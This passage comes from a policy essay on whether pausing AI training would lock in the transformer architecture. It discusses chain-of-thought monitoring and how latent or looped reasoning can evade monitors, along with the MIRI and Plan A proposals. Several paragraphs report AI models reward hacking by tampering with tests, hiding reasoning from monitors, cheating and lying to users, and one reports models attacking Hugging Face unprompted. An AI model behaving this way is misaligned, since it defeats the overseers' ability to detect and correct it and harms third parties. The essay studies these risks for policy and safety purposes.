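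Users can slow down replacement too. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. The complaints kept one model available longer but did nothing to preserve the transformer, because users missed the model's manner rather than its architecture.

### Models that nobody can recall

A company can switch off a model that it runs on its own computers. But once the company publishes the weights, other people can keep copies for as long as they like, which is a form of persistence that reactors don't have.

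On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, whose weights can be downloaded. The joint investigation began in April, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). It looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones.

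The chairmen compared the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarises their warning that removing the AI models once they were established would take several years and billions of dollars.

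The evidence for a delay of years comes mostly from the comparison with telephone equipment. For AI models themselves, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) states that replacing adapted versions "can take months of work". Finding them may be harder, because a company can download a model, modify it, rename it and build it into a product that other companies buy without knowing where the model came from.

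Even a few months per product could add up to years across an economy, especially if companies have to trace each model through several suppliers. But these difficulties concern particular models and their origin, and a business could replace a Chinese transformer with an American one without changing the architecture. The spread of Chinese models might even reduce dependence on transformers, since Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 are hybrids.

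Old copies of a model can survive without locking in its architecture. A model from 2023 may remain on thousands of hard drives, but it is not dominant if nearly everyone has moved to a better one. Public weights matter more for a restriction's effect on safety than for lock-in. A regulator can order the owner of a nuclear plant to fit a new valve, as the NRC did after Three Mile Island, but it cannot send a repair to model copies whose owners are unknown. If a pause left people with no better model to move to, more of them would keep using the faulty copies.

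### The chips beneath the architecture

The individual model is the easiest of the three layers to replace, at least for a company that knows it is using one. The architecture is harder to change, but developers have already altered much of it. AI is tied most firmly to chips that are good at matrix multiplication, because chips take years to design and the industry has little reason to build other kinds.

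Hybrids spread quickly partly because they suit existing hardware. Researchers have arranged the calculations in linear attention so that GPUs can do much of the work in parallel. An architecture that needed a very different kind of calculation would run poorly on current chips, as capsule networks did. Its supporters might have to wait until hardware built for another purpose happened to suit it, as GPUs did for neural networks. A pause on training would not create this obstacle, but could prolong it if chip companies saw even less reason to take risks on new designs.

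The move to hybrids is useful evidence for critics of a pause, who need to show that a better design could displace the transformer if governments left developers alone. It also suggests that one could do so after a pause, as long as researchers had been free to develop it in the meantime. But hybrids use much less memory, and Chen and colleagues accept that cost alone could explain why companies adopted them. The spread of hybrids is therefore weak evidence that companies would adopt a design whose main advantage was safety.

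## Whether the present AI design is less safe than its alternatives

The lock-in argument requires a safer architecture that a restriction would keep out of use. Researchers cannot identify one from accident statistics, because nearly all widely used language models have been transformers or close relatives. They can instead compare designs by how well people understand a model and how easily people can tell that it is about to do something harmful. On those measures, some proposed designs look better than the ordinary transformer and others look worse.

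### Models that people can take apart

Critics of a pause are right that nobody understands today's models well. A large transformer has billions of weights, and a single neuron, one of its small calculating units, may respond to many unrelated things. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent this by forcing most of the weights to be zero, which removes connections between units. After each training step, they kept the largest values in each table of weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

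The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they stripped the model down to the smallest set of parts that could still do it, which they call a circuit. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 parts and 9 connections. In it, one neuron detected a quotation mark, another distinguished single from double, and an attention step copied that information to where the quotation had to close.

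The researchers could also predict mistakes once they understood a circuit. One model determined how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so they expected a long list to dilute the signal. The model did fail on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This suggests that researchers can learn something about the models people use by studying sparse ones.

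Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. At that ratio, an answer that now costs one cent would cost $1 to $10. They expect that sparse models will probably never match the best ordinary ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be understood individually, which is not true of ordinary models. But it treats sparse models as a place to develop methods for ordinary ones, not as a replacement for them.

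Weight-sparse models are therefore a poor example of a safer design that a pause would keep off the market, since hardly anyone would buy one. They are also still transformers, so a company could adopt them without giving up the incumbent architecture. A pause could obstruct the research, though. Gao and colleagues would like to build a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. At 100 to 1,000 times that amount, the sparse version would need 6 to 60 times the training compute estimated for gpt-oss-120B in the previous section. The real figure would be lower, because methods developed since 2020 can reach GPT-3's ability with less compute. A cap on training compute might still stop the project unless the rule exempted it.

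### An AI that only answers questions

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues proposed a bigger change in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They worry most about agents, AI systems that pursue goals by acting in the world. Their alternative, Scientist AI, would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer.

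Even a system that only makes predictions can affect the world. If it forecast a bank run and people believed it, the forecast could cause the run, and a system rewarded in training for accurate forecasts might learn to make them come true. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a training objective that does not depend on what happens when the system interacts with the world, and letting users ask only about hypothetical situations in which its answer has no effect.

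The three main uses proposed for Scientist AI are helping human researchers, checking what an ordinary agent is about to do, and helping people build more capable AI safely. The paper is a research plan with no trained system to compare with an ordinary model, so nobody can say how much capability the design would lose. Some of the loss is deliberate, because a Scientist AI would not do the jobs that companies now sell agents to do.

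The proposal also may not need a new architecture. It mostly concerns what a system learns to do and how people use it, and its parts might well be transformers. A rule against new architectures might not affect it, but a halt to large training runs could block a full-sized version. Bengio evidently does not think this risk rules out a pause, since he signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month halt to the largest training runs.

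### Reasoning that people can read

The ordinary transformer has to write down some of its reasoning when it works on a hard problem, which is a safety advantage its inventors did not plan.

Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much the model can calculate before it writes the next one. In *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) compares written reasoning to jotting down the working for a maths problem. Suppose a model can do four steps of a calculation in one pass through its layers, and a problem takes twelve steps, each of which depends on the last. The model must write down its results after steps four and eight, where anyone who reads the text can see them.

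*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should use AI models' written reasoning for safety. Korbak, Balesni and their colleagues work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute and other organisations that rarely publish together. Under their proposal, a second AI system, called a monitor, would read each model's reasoning and flag anything suspicious, so that the developer could block the action or investigate it. On hard enough tasks, a transformer has to use text as its working memory. It often writes out its reasoning on easier tasks too, although it doesn't have to, and a monitor can also read that reasoning.

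They think the most serious harms, such as sabotage that takes planning and secrecy, would probably require a lot of reasoning. But they make no guarantee. A model could write harmless-looking steps while the harmful part of the calculation stays in its internal numbers, and some dangerous acts need little thought.

Monitoring models' written reasoning has worked fairly well in practice. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o read the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger model, as it worked on programming tasks. This could be far more effective at catching cheating than watching only what the model did. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports the same advantage for later models. Models have sometimes written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning before doing so.

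Written reasoning also helps after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without being instructed to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*).

If this is right, freezing the present architecture would preserve a safety feature. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) comes close to arguing this. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The roadmap states that for a safety case based on chain-of-thought monitoring to work, the most advanced AIs "have to keep looking like LLMs" (large language models) whose reasoning people can monitor.

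Korbak and colleagues want to keep models' written reasoning, but they are more cautious about committing to the present design. They think it plausible, though far from clear, that training a model's reasoning directly could make the model behave much better, while making the text a less faithful record of its calculations. A firm rule protecting written reasoning in its current form might prevent such training, which would be a small example of lock-in.

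### What the written reasoning leaves out

The main objection is that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer. Anthropic researchers tested this in 2025 by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 percent of the time.

Newer models can also do more without writing out their reasoning. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), researchers gave leading models a fixed string of meaningless tokens to process before answering. Without being trained specifically to do so, the models used the extra processing to do more calculation, and the text did not show what they had calculated.

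These results weaken the case for relying on written reasoning alone, but monitoring that reasoning can still be useful. A hint that gives away the answer takes almost no working memory, so the model doesn't need to write about it. A long plan is harder to carry out without writing out the reasoning. Even a monitor that misses most harmful attempts can help. If it caught only 40 percent of them, and the attempts were independent, it would have a 92 percent chance of catching at least one of five. The developer could then investigate the model. However, the attempts may not be independent, because whatever hides one from the monitor may hide the others too.

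### Reasoning that stays in the numbers

Latent reasoning threatens monitoring more directly than the hybrids in the previous section do. Those hybrids change how a model stores text, but they still write their reasoning in words.

One version is Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024. Coconut feeds the vector from the model's last layer back in as input instead of turning it into a token. A vector can carry much more than one word, including several possible next steps at once, but people cannot read it directly. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) attributes the interest in such methods to efforts to make reasoning more efficient.

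Another version is recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, which Geiping and colleagues demonstrated in 2025. The model sends each token through some of the same layers several times before writing the next one. In the earlier example, a model that looped three times could do all twelve steps in one go and would have no intermediate results to write down. Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs its 22 layers twice, which gives it the depth of a 44-layer model without the extra weights.

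The essay *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* collects the number of loops in several other models:

| Looped model | Parameters | Loops |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn (Geiping and colleagues, 2025) | 3.5 billion | About 32 in training, up to 64 in use |
| Ouro (2025) | 1.4 or 2.6 billion | 4 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B (2026) | 3 billion | 2 |
| Loopie (2026) | 20 billion | 2 |

The later models in the table use far fewer loops than Huginn, perhaps because a few loops give the best performance for the computing power used.

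Until 2026, the leading companies seemed to avoid latent reasoning. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at the evaluation group METR, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all told METR that they did not use architectures that reason in "neuralese", a nickname for vectors that people can't read. Then, in early September, The Information reported that OpenAI had built its new model, Astra, partly as a looped transformer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if this was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

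OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers also told critics they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. The essay on Astra gives a guess of three or four loops, based on Pachocki's figure. A 32-layer model that loops twice should be no harder to monitor than an ordinary 64-layer one.

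A factor of two may still matter a good deal. The same essay cites experiments in which a model needed only 1.3 times as many layers to do tasks twice as long without written reasoning. At that rate, doubling the layers would let a model do tasks about six times as long. The essay says that the experiments had several confounding factors and that looping probably adds less than new layers do. But Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher whom it quotes, thinks a limit on depth offers little protection unless it is very low.

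Several experts worried more about later models than about Astra. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, asked whether OpenAI could simply increase the number of loops. An ordinary transformer can't be deepened this way, because adding layers requires more training. Others feared that rival companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all.

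The looped transformer, the most prominent recent departure from the ordinary transformer, is evidence against the claim that a free market would move to a safer design. Its attraction is efficiency, and safety researchers mostly wish that OpenAI had not pursued it.

### Testing the newer designs

Early tests suggest that the newer designs are not always harder to monitor. Google DeepMind researchers examined DiffusionGemma, a diffusion model that revises a block of text over as many as 48 rounds. Between rounds it passes on a draft together with vectors that people cannot read directly. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, measured its opaque serial depth, which is the longest chain of calculations that never passes through a form people can read. If the vectors count as unreadable, DiffusionGemma's chain is 28.6 times as long as that of Gemma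 4, the ordinary model it comes from. (This is the worst case, since the model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds.)

The researchers then tried to make the vectors readable by replacing each one with a short list of the tokens the model considered most likely, leaving out any with a probability below 3 percent. The model did just as well on standard tests, so it had not needed the rest of the information. Most of the listed tokens were guesses at the final text in that place or nearby. If people can read these lists, the chain is only 1.1 times as long as Gemma 4's. In separate tests, a monitor got about as much information from either model's output.

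Engels and colleagues warn that this may not hold for later models. DiffusionGemma has a step that pushes its vectors towards the meanings of ordinary words, and a model with a different design or more training of another kind could lose that property.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, ran a similar test on looped transformers. They gave models questions with and without a hint, then checked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that a model had relied on the hint. If a model gets 30 percent right without the hint and 90 percent with it, at least two-thirds of its correct answers with the hint must be due to it. If the monitor spots the hint's influence in half of the correct answers, the score is 0.50 / 0.67, or 75 percent.

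The researchers could change the number of loops in Ouro without retraining it, which separates the effect of looping from that of training. The scores below are for the smaller Ouro model when the researchers had told it to leave the hint out of its reasoning:

| Subject | Score with 4 loops | Score with 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

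Extra loops clearly made the reasoning less informative in these subjects, though not consistently in the other five sets of questions. However, looped models did no worse overall than ordinary models of similar size or depth, but this comparison is less reliable because the models also differed in training data and methods. The science score was also low at four loops, Ouro's usual setting, so looping was far from the only problem.

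Methods like Coconut have had mixed results too. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* compares latent with written reasoning on maths problems and general questions, again using hints. Whether latent reasoning was harder to monitor depended on the task and the monitor.

All of these models are much smaller than Astra. The tests show that a new architecture can keep most of the transformer's readability if its designers take care, and that more hidden depth can reduce that readability. They provide no evidence that any of these designs is easier to monitor than the ordinary transformer.

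### Failures that come from training

Architecture may matter less than how developers train a model. Reward hacking, the cheating that Baker and colleagues monitored, comes from flaws in the goal that developers set during training. If developers reward a programming model whenever its code passes a set of tests, the model may learn to tamper with the tests. A Mamba model, a hybrid or a weight-sparse transformer trained with the same reward could learn to do the same, although people might find it easier to see how the weight-sparse transformer did it.

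Training for long tasks has caused other problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited use inside the company, it failed in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and restored limited access, all without needing a new architecture.

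Training can also make a model's written reasoning less useful for monitoring, even if the architecture stays the same. If developers reward reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to write what developers want to see. Most developers therefore try not to grade the reasoning, but several companies have done so by accident. OpenAI found that it had done this with several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It saw no clear loss of monitorability, but it would expect one if the training pressure were strong enough.

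Astra shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of architecture from those of training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks. OpenAI credits changes to the training, from the choice of data to the grading. But Astra was also harder to monitor than Sol and less likely to mention incriminating facts in its reasoning. Pachocki said this decline in monitorability had causes independent of the architectural changes, though an outsider might blame the loops.

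A later OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), partly supports him. It found that models can do more without written reasoning as they get better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can give it more control over what it writes, and so can training on text from other models. Some architectural changes also increase what a model can do without written reasoning. The researchers call their measures imperfect, but they expect monitoring to get harder as models improve. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) uses other evidence and also links better text prediction to greater ability without written reasoning.

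Training can also repair some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its reasoning makes its answer easier to predict. The method improved monitorability in all three models tested, each of which had come to produce less informative reasoning. One had learned to shorten its reasoning, one had learned to hide things from a monitor, and the third had trained on artificial documents. The researchers don't yet know whether the gains would survive further training, or how well the method would work as models learn to do more of their reasoning without writing it out.

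Given these findings, freezing the present design may not keep its reasoning readable. A rule against latent reasoning would not address the other causes of decline, because developers could still make ordinary transformers that need to write out less of their reasoning. A halt to larger training runs would address more of these causes, since it would also slow the improvement in text prediction. But neither measure would make Astra's reasoning as readable as its predecessor's, and if Greenblatt's dial exists, OpenAI could turn it up without starting a large new training run.

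## Two international plans to halt or slow AI

Whether a pause would keep a safer architecture out of use depends on what the pause forbids. Two groups have published international plans detailed enough to check. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, released a draft agreement in November 2025. The AI Futures Project, a team of forecasters who recommend a policy called Plan A, published *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario, in July 2026.

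Both plans aim to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than people at every mental task, and both depend on a deal between the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate in the MIRI draft that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Their proposed agreement would stop development until researchers could make superintelligence safe, which might take decades. Plan A would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the forecasters believe people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough for the world to get ready.

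### What people could still train

The draft agreement sets its limits by training compute:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Developers must submit their code and data, use approved methods and get permission |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

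Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach the lower limit in a week and the upper one in two years. Anyone with more computing power than that would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility.

As a rule of thumb, the lower limit allows models of up to about 9 billion parameters, and the upper one up to about 90 billion. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and a common recipe uses about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs roughly 120 × N² operations. Many developers now use far more text per parameter, so their models would have to be smaller to stay within the limits.

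The lower limit leaves a lot of room for first experiments. Training the largest model in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 1/400 of the amount that would trigger monitoring. But that work was mainly on translation. It took much larger models, such as GPT-3 at about 3 × 10²³ operations, to show what the transformer could do more generally. A training run of that size would need permission.

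People could go on using existing models, including those too large to train under the new rules. Scher and colleagues put the number of such models at 50 to 100 in mid-2025. Many have public weights, so nobody could stop people from running them. This grandfathering would put new designs at a disadvantage. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, for example, took five times as much compute as any new model could legally use. A new architecture would have to be about five times as efficient to match it, but the agreement also restricts research that would dramatically cut the compute needed. The inventor of a safer design might therefore have no legal way to make it as capable as old models that anyone can still use.

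That doesn't necessarily make the world less safe. A poorly understood AI design may be tolerable if it stays weak, just as small light-water reactors worried Alvin Weinberg less than large ones. Scher and colleagues judged that models trained below their proposed limit with mid-2025 methods would not be dangerous, and that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. The second judgement is harder to defend now that models are much more capable, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. An agreement signed now would leave stronger models in use than the agreement they had in mind, so it would matter more if the incumbent design were unsafe.

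### Why the draft also restricts research

A limit on training compute would not stay effective for long if methods kept improving. According to Scher and colleagues, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year on past trends. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit and eventually monitor home computers.

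Progress also comes in jumps. Scher's team cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another jump of that size could come with little warning. The team still worries that an approach outside deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) might succeed with so little compute that it would fall below the limits.

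The agreement therefore restricts methods that would significantly raise the abilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically cut the compute it needs. It also restricts ways of training AI outside monitored facilities and the development of better AI chips. An international office, the Research Controls division, would classify each restricted activity as controlled or banned. Researchers could continue controlled work if they let officials monitor it. Banned work would have to stop, and governments would also have to prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing it.

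The lock-in argument requires that restrictions stop designs that might replace the current architecture, and these rules have nearly that purpose. But they are narrower than a ban on new architectures, since a design that is easier to understand but no more capable or efficient should fall outside them.

Officials would have to judge this before anyone had trained a large version, which would be difficult. The draft permits research on specific applications, and in 2017 translation would have looked like one, so an official might well have allowed the transformer. An official who knew that history might be much stricter with the next architecture that looked harmless.

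The restriction on chips could affect architecture for longer than the limits on training would. If a new design ran inefficiently on present chips, engineers could not freely develop more efficient hardware for it. When the agreement ended, the available chips would still suit the transformer.

### Getting a method onto the list

Between the two compute limits, developers could use only methods on an official list, the AI Technique Whitelist. The draft counts architectures among these methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would check the training code against the list and approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse. The inspectors would treat a novel method as evidence that someone had done restricted research.

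A technical body would write the list and could add to it, but the United States and China could each veto an addition. The draft sets no standard for adding a new method and no deadline for a decision. Researchers may ask the Research Controls division to reconsider what counts as restricted, but the draft describes no procedure for asking to have the list reconsidered.

The rules would also be quicker to tighten than to loosen. If waiting posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately change the compute limits or the boundaries of restricted research for up to 30 days. After that, the change would need both governments' approval. An engineer with a safer architecture could rarely claim that waiting posed such a risk.

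Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. That is a good reason to limit compute instead, which leaves the choice of architecture to the developer. It is a weaker reason to regulate by a list of methods, because the list will suit whatever methods were in use when officials wrote it, much as American reactor rules suited light-water reactors.

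### Exceptions for safety work

The technical body could grant exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its head considers safe, subject to a veto by either government. An exception could even allow a supervised training run above 10²⁴ operations. But a safety evaluation normally tests an existing model, so that exception may not cover training a new kind of model to find out whether it is safer. Supporters of such training might have to argue that it qualifies as one of the other activities the head considers safe.

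Much of the research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) would need no exception. Researchers could examine existing models, test ways of monitoring them, retrain them within the limit of 10²³ operations, and train small models of their own. They would probably need an exception for the weight-sparse version of GPT-3 that Gao and colleagues would like to study, because training it could take up to 300 times the upper limit.

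The agreement would have no end date. Its members would review it every three years but could amend it only if the United States and China agreed. A country could leave after a year's notice, but it would have to hand over its large clusters of AI chips or make them unusable.

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers should have a years-long record of solving the problems they work on, and experts should agree that their methods would work for superintelligence. Governments should have strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to continue development. In a 2026 conference version of the paper, Scher and colleagues link the agreement to a late 2025 public statement signed by tens of thousands of people. The statement called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe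 and the public strongly supported it.

These conditions could favour the architecture already in use. Researchers would spend the halt learning to control the models they had, most of them transformers. If they succeeded, the international project would have strong reason to build another transformer. But if the best solution needed a different architecture, researchers would have to show that it worked, which might require the large training runs that the agreement forbids until someone has a solution. The hold on retroviral gene therapy avoided this problem because it lasted only months and did not stop laboratory work.

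### Plan A and the preference for computing power

Plan A would let AI keep improving under joint control. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would track down existing chips, control the supply of new ones and move them into data centres that both sides could inspect. They would raise the limit on AI's abilities at the same pace in both countries during the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s, they would pause when AIs were about as capable as the most brilliant people, and use those AIs to work on alignment under heavy guard. Alexander writes of spending about ten years on this, although the pause in the scenario lasts only until about 2040.

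Until then, the plan steers progress towards more training compute and away from new algorithms, mainly because algorithms could leak to secret projects. The forecasters expect inspectors to find about 98.5 percent of existing chips, so a government might hide the other 1.5 percent. The legal projects would then start with about 66 times as much computing power as the hidden one. Adding chips until they had ten times as much would increase their lead to about 660 times. If the same tenfold improvement came from a better algorithm that leaked, the hidden project would also improve tenfold and the lead would stay at 66 times.

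Algorithms would leak because the plan requires companies to publish nearly all frontier research, including their algorithms and code. They would keep private mainly the models' weights and much of the training data. The forecasters guess, very roughly, that two-thirds of algorithmic progress would reach secret projects.

They accept this because they worry even more about bad regulation. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the team, says the plan's first principle is buying time and its second is open research. Open research would let outside experts check a company's safety claims, rather than only a few officials and the company's own staff. Companies would also have less reason to race for better algorithms, because they could not keep them to themselves. They would have less reason to adopt latent reasoning, which makes models harder to monitor,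 because their rivals would immediately get any competitive benefit too.

The effect on new designs is mixed. Several years of heavy spending on data centres for existing kinds of model would strengthen those models while their rivals waited, a pattern that worsens lock-in in Arthur's model. Inventors would also have to give away any safer architecture, which weakens their reason to try one, as in Cowan's bandit model. A short head start might still give them some reason to try.

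But trials would be much easier to arrange than they are now. Anyone could rent computing power in the research data centres and get the same access to frontier models as the leading companies' researchers. An academic who suspected that a neglected architecture was safer could test it without working at OpenAI. Supporters of the molten-salt reactor had no similar way to run trials once the AEC ended their funding.

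A pause can also include an effort to replace the present design, which Plan A treats as temporary. Alexander hopes that during the pause researchers would replace today's models with "some sort of more mathematical AI that it's possible to prove things about". He calls this the best case. It is speculative because nobody has such a system, and the AIs helping to invent it might not be trustworthy.

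Plan A limits the length of the pause for other reasons, but the limit also reduces the risk of lock-in. Alexander expects that an agreement lasting fifty years would probably collapse, as arms control treaties have, and that a secret project might become dangerous after a decade or so. Chips and algorithms would also improve until a university could train a dangerous model, and then neither government could verify that the other was keeping its promises. Plan A therefore gives researchers a rough deadline, whereas the MIRI draft lets them wait as long as necessary.

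### Limiting chips and letting algorithms improve

In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a staff member of Lightcone, which helped produce the scenario, proposed a variant of Plan A called Plan A*. Governments would heavily restrict the supply of chips instead of building large numbers of data centres. Algorithms would continue to improve, but more slowly, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments. The staff member thought that in many cases this alone would give 15 to 30 years of extra time.

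Of the plans considered here, this variant would do the least to entrench the transformer. The transformer's supporters could no longer stay ahead by training larger versions, and a better architecture would be one of the few remaining ways to make progress. However, scarce chips would encourage people to look for more efficient architectures, which are not necessarily safer. Hybrids would do well, but a weight-sparse model that needed at least 100 times the compute would be impractical. Plan A, with its abundant chips, would better suit a design that needs a lot of compute but is easy to understand.

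The variant also increases the danger that concerns MIRI, because each better algorithm reduces the number of chips a secret project needs. A commenter in the same discussion thought even Plan A did too little about this, and wanted governments to confine advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances and, where possible, direct their work towards designs that are easier to align.

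One of the scenario's writers replied that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to assess AI's risks. The limits would also leave fewer people able to notice a flaw in the favoured design.

### Would a pause starve safety research?

Nora Belrose's 2023 objection applies to any plan that stops researchers from building stronger models. Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they watch how it fails, change it and try again. A pause at the level of GPT-4, then the leading model, would have left safety researchers testing their ideas on a system that Belrose thought was already aligned about as well as it could be.

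As evidence, Belrose pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when people who worried about AI had nothing like a general-purpose model to study. They mostly produced theory, which in Belrose's view did very little good and spread some misleading ideas. Belrose also argued that safety research is almost inseparable from research that makes AI more capable. For instance, training models on people's feedback made them both better behaved and more useful, so a ban on more capable AI might easily have prohibited it.

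The MIRI draft suggests one reply, which is that researchers have not yet solved the problems of existing models. Scher and colleagues point out that users can still trick leading models into breaking their rules, and that reasoning models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite developers' efforts to prevent it. Belrose regarded the tricks as a separate problem from alignment, but the cheating and lying are harder to separate from it.

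This evidence partly supports Belrose too. Cheating by reasoning models became a prominent problem only after 2023, once companies began training models to reason at length. Researchers could study the cheating because those models existed, and the same models made written reasoning a much more useful safety tool. A strict pause in 2023 might have delayed both the cheating and the use of written reasoning to make models safer.

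A limit on compute alone would probably not have done so. DeepSeek-R1, one of the first reasoning models with public weights, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, several times less than outside estimates for GPT-4. Safety researchers therefore lose more from a freeze on methods than from a limit on size. But R1 also shows why MIRI wants to restrict methods, since it was better than GPT-4 at hard problems with less compute.

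Researchers can learn a lot about architecture from small or existing models. In work from 2025 and 2026, Gao, Wang, Engels and their colleagues used such models to study sparse, looped and diffusion designs, so much of that work could have continued during a halt to the largest training runs.

Other findings, such as the failures of OpenAI's model for long tasks and the decline in monitorability from one generation to the next, required newer models. A pause of a year or two would probably do little harm to safety research, because the open questions about present models would take longer than that to answer. Over twenty years, the lack of feedback from newer models could become a serious problem.

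Scher and colleagues want to stop early because nobody can tell which training run will produce a dangerous system. Once one exists, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how they train its successors. Plan A accepts more risk of producing such a system, and in return gives safety researchers much stronger models to study and to use as assistants. Scher's team doubts that these assistants would help enough, because the first ones might be too weak to solve alignment and stronger ones might be untrustworthy.

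Some supporters of a halt don't think feedback from large models matters much. The commenter who wanted to restrict AI knowledge favoured a handful of theorists, including MIRI's, for whose work computing power is "basically useless". If these supporters are right, a halt would not set back the theorists' work. But Belrose thought this kind of research had already failed, and the commenter gave no example of a problem it had solved since.

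### Loopholes and stored-up computing power

Belrose also predicted that companies would exploit gaps in the definition of a restricted model. They might build a model with fewer parameters than GPT-4 that used each parameter more efficiently, and this would distort research in ways that are hard to foresee. For example, a limit on parameters would encourage looped transformers, which can be harder to monitor. The MIRI draft instead limits the number of operations, so extra loops in training would count toward the limit.

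Counting operations creates a different bias, towards architectures that get the most ability from each operation, and a developer has no reason to use part of the allowance to make a model readable. The list of approved methods would close many of the remaining gaps, but new architectures could also have got through those gaps. A government that wants to prevent evasion and keep the search for safer designs open can't fully do both with a general list. It would have to decide which new designs to exempt.

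Another objection is that a pause could stop AI training but not chip development. Belrose noted that chip performance for a given price had doubled about every 2.5 years, which means 16-fold in a decade. If such a pause ended suddenly, companies could train far larger models almost at once. They would be in a hurry, which tends to favour the most proven design, as it did with reactors. Years of delayed investment could then go into the transformer just when other architectures were ready to be tested at full size.

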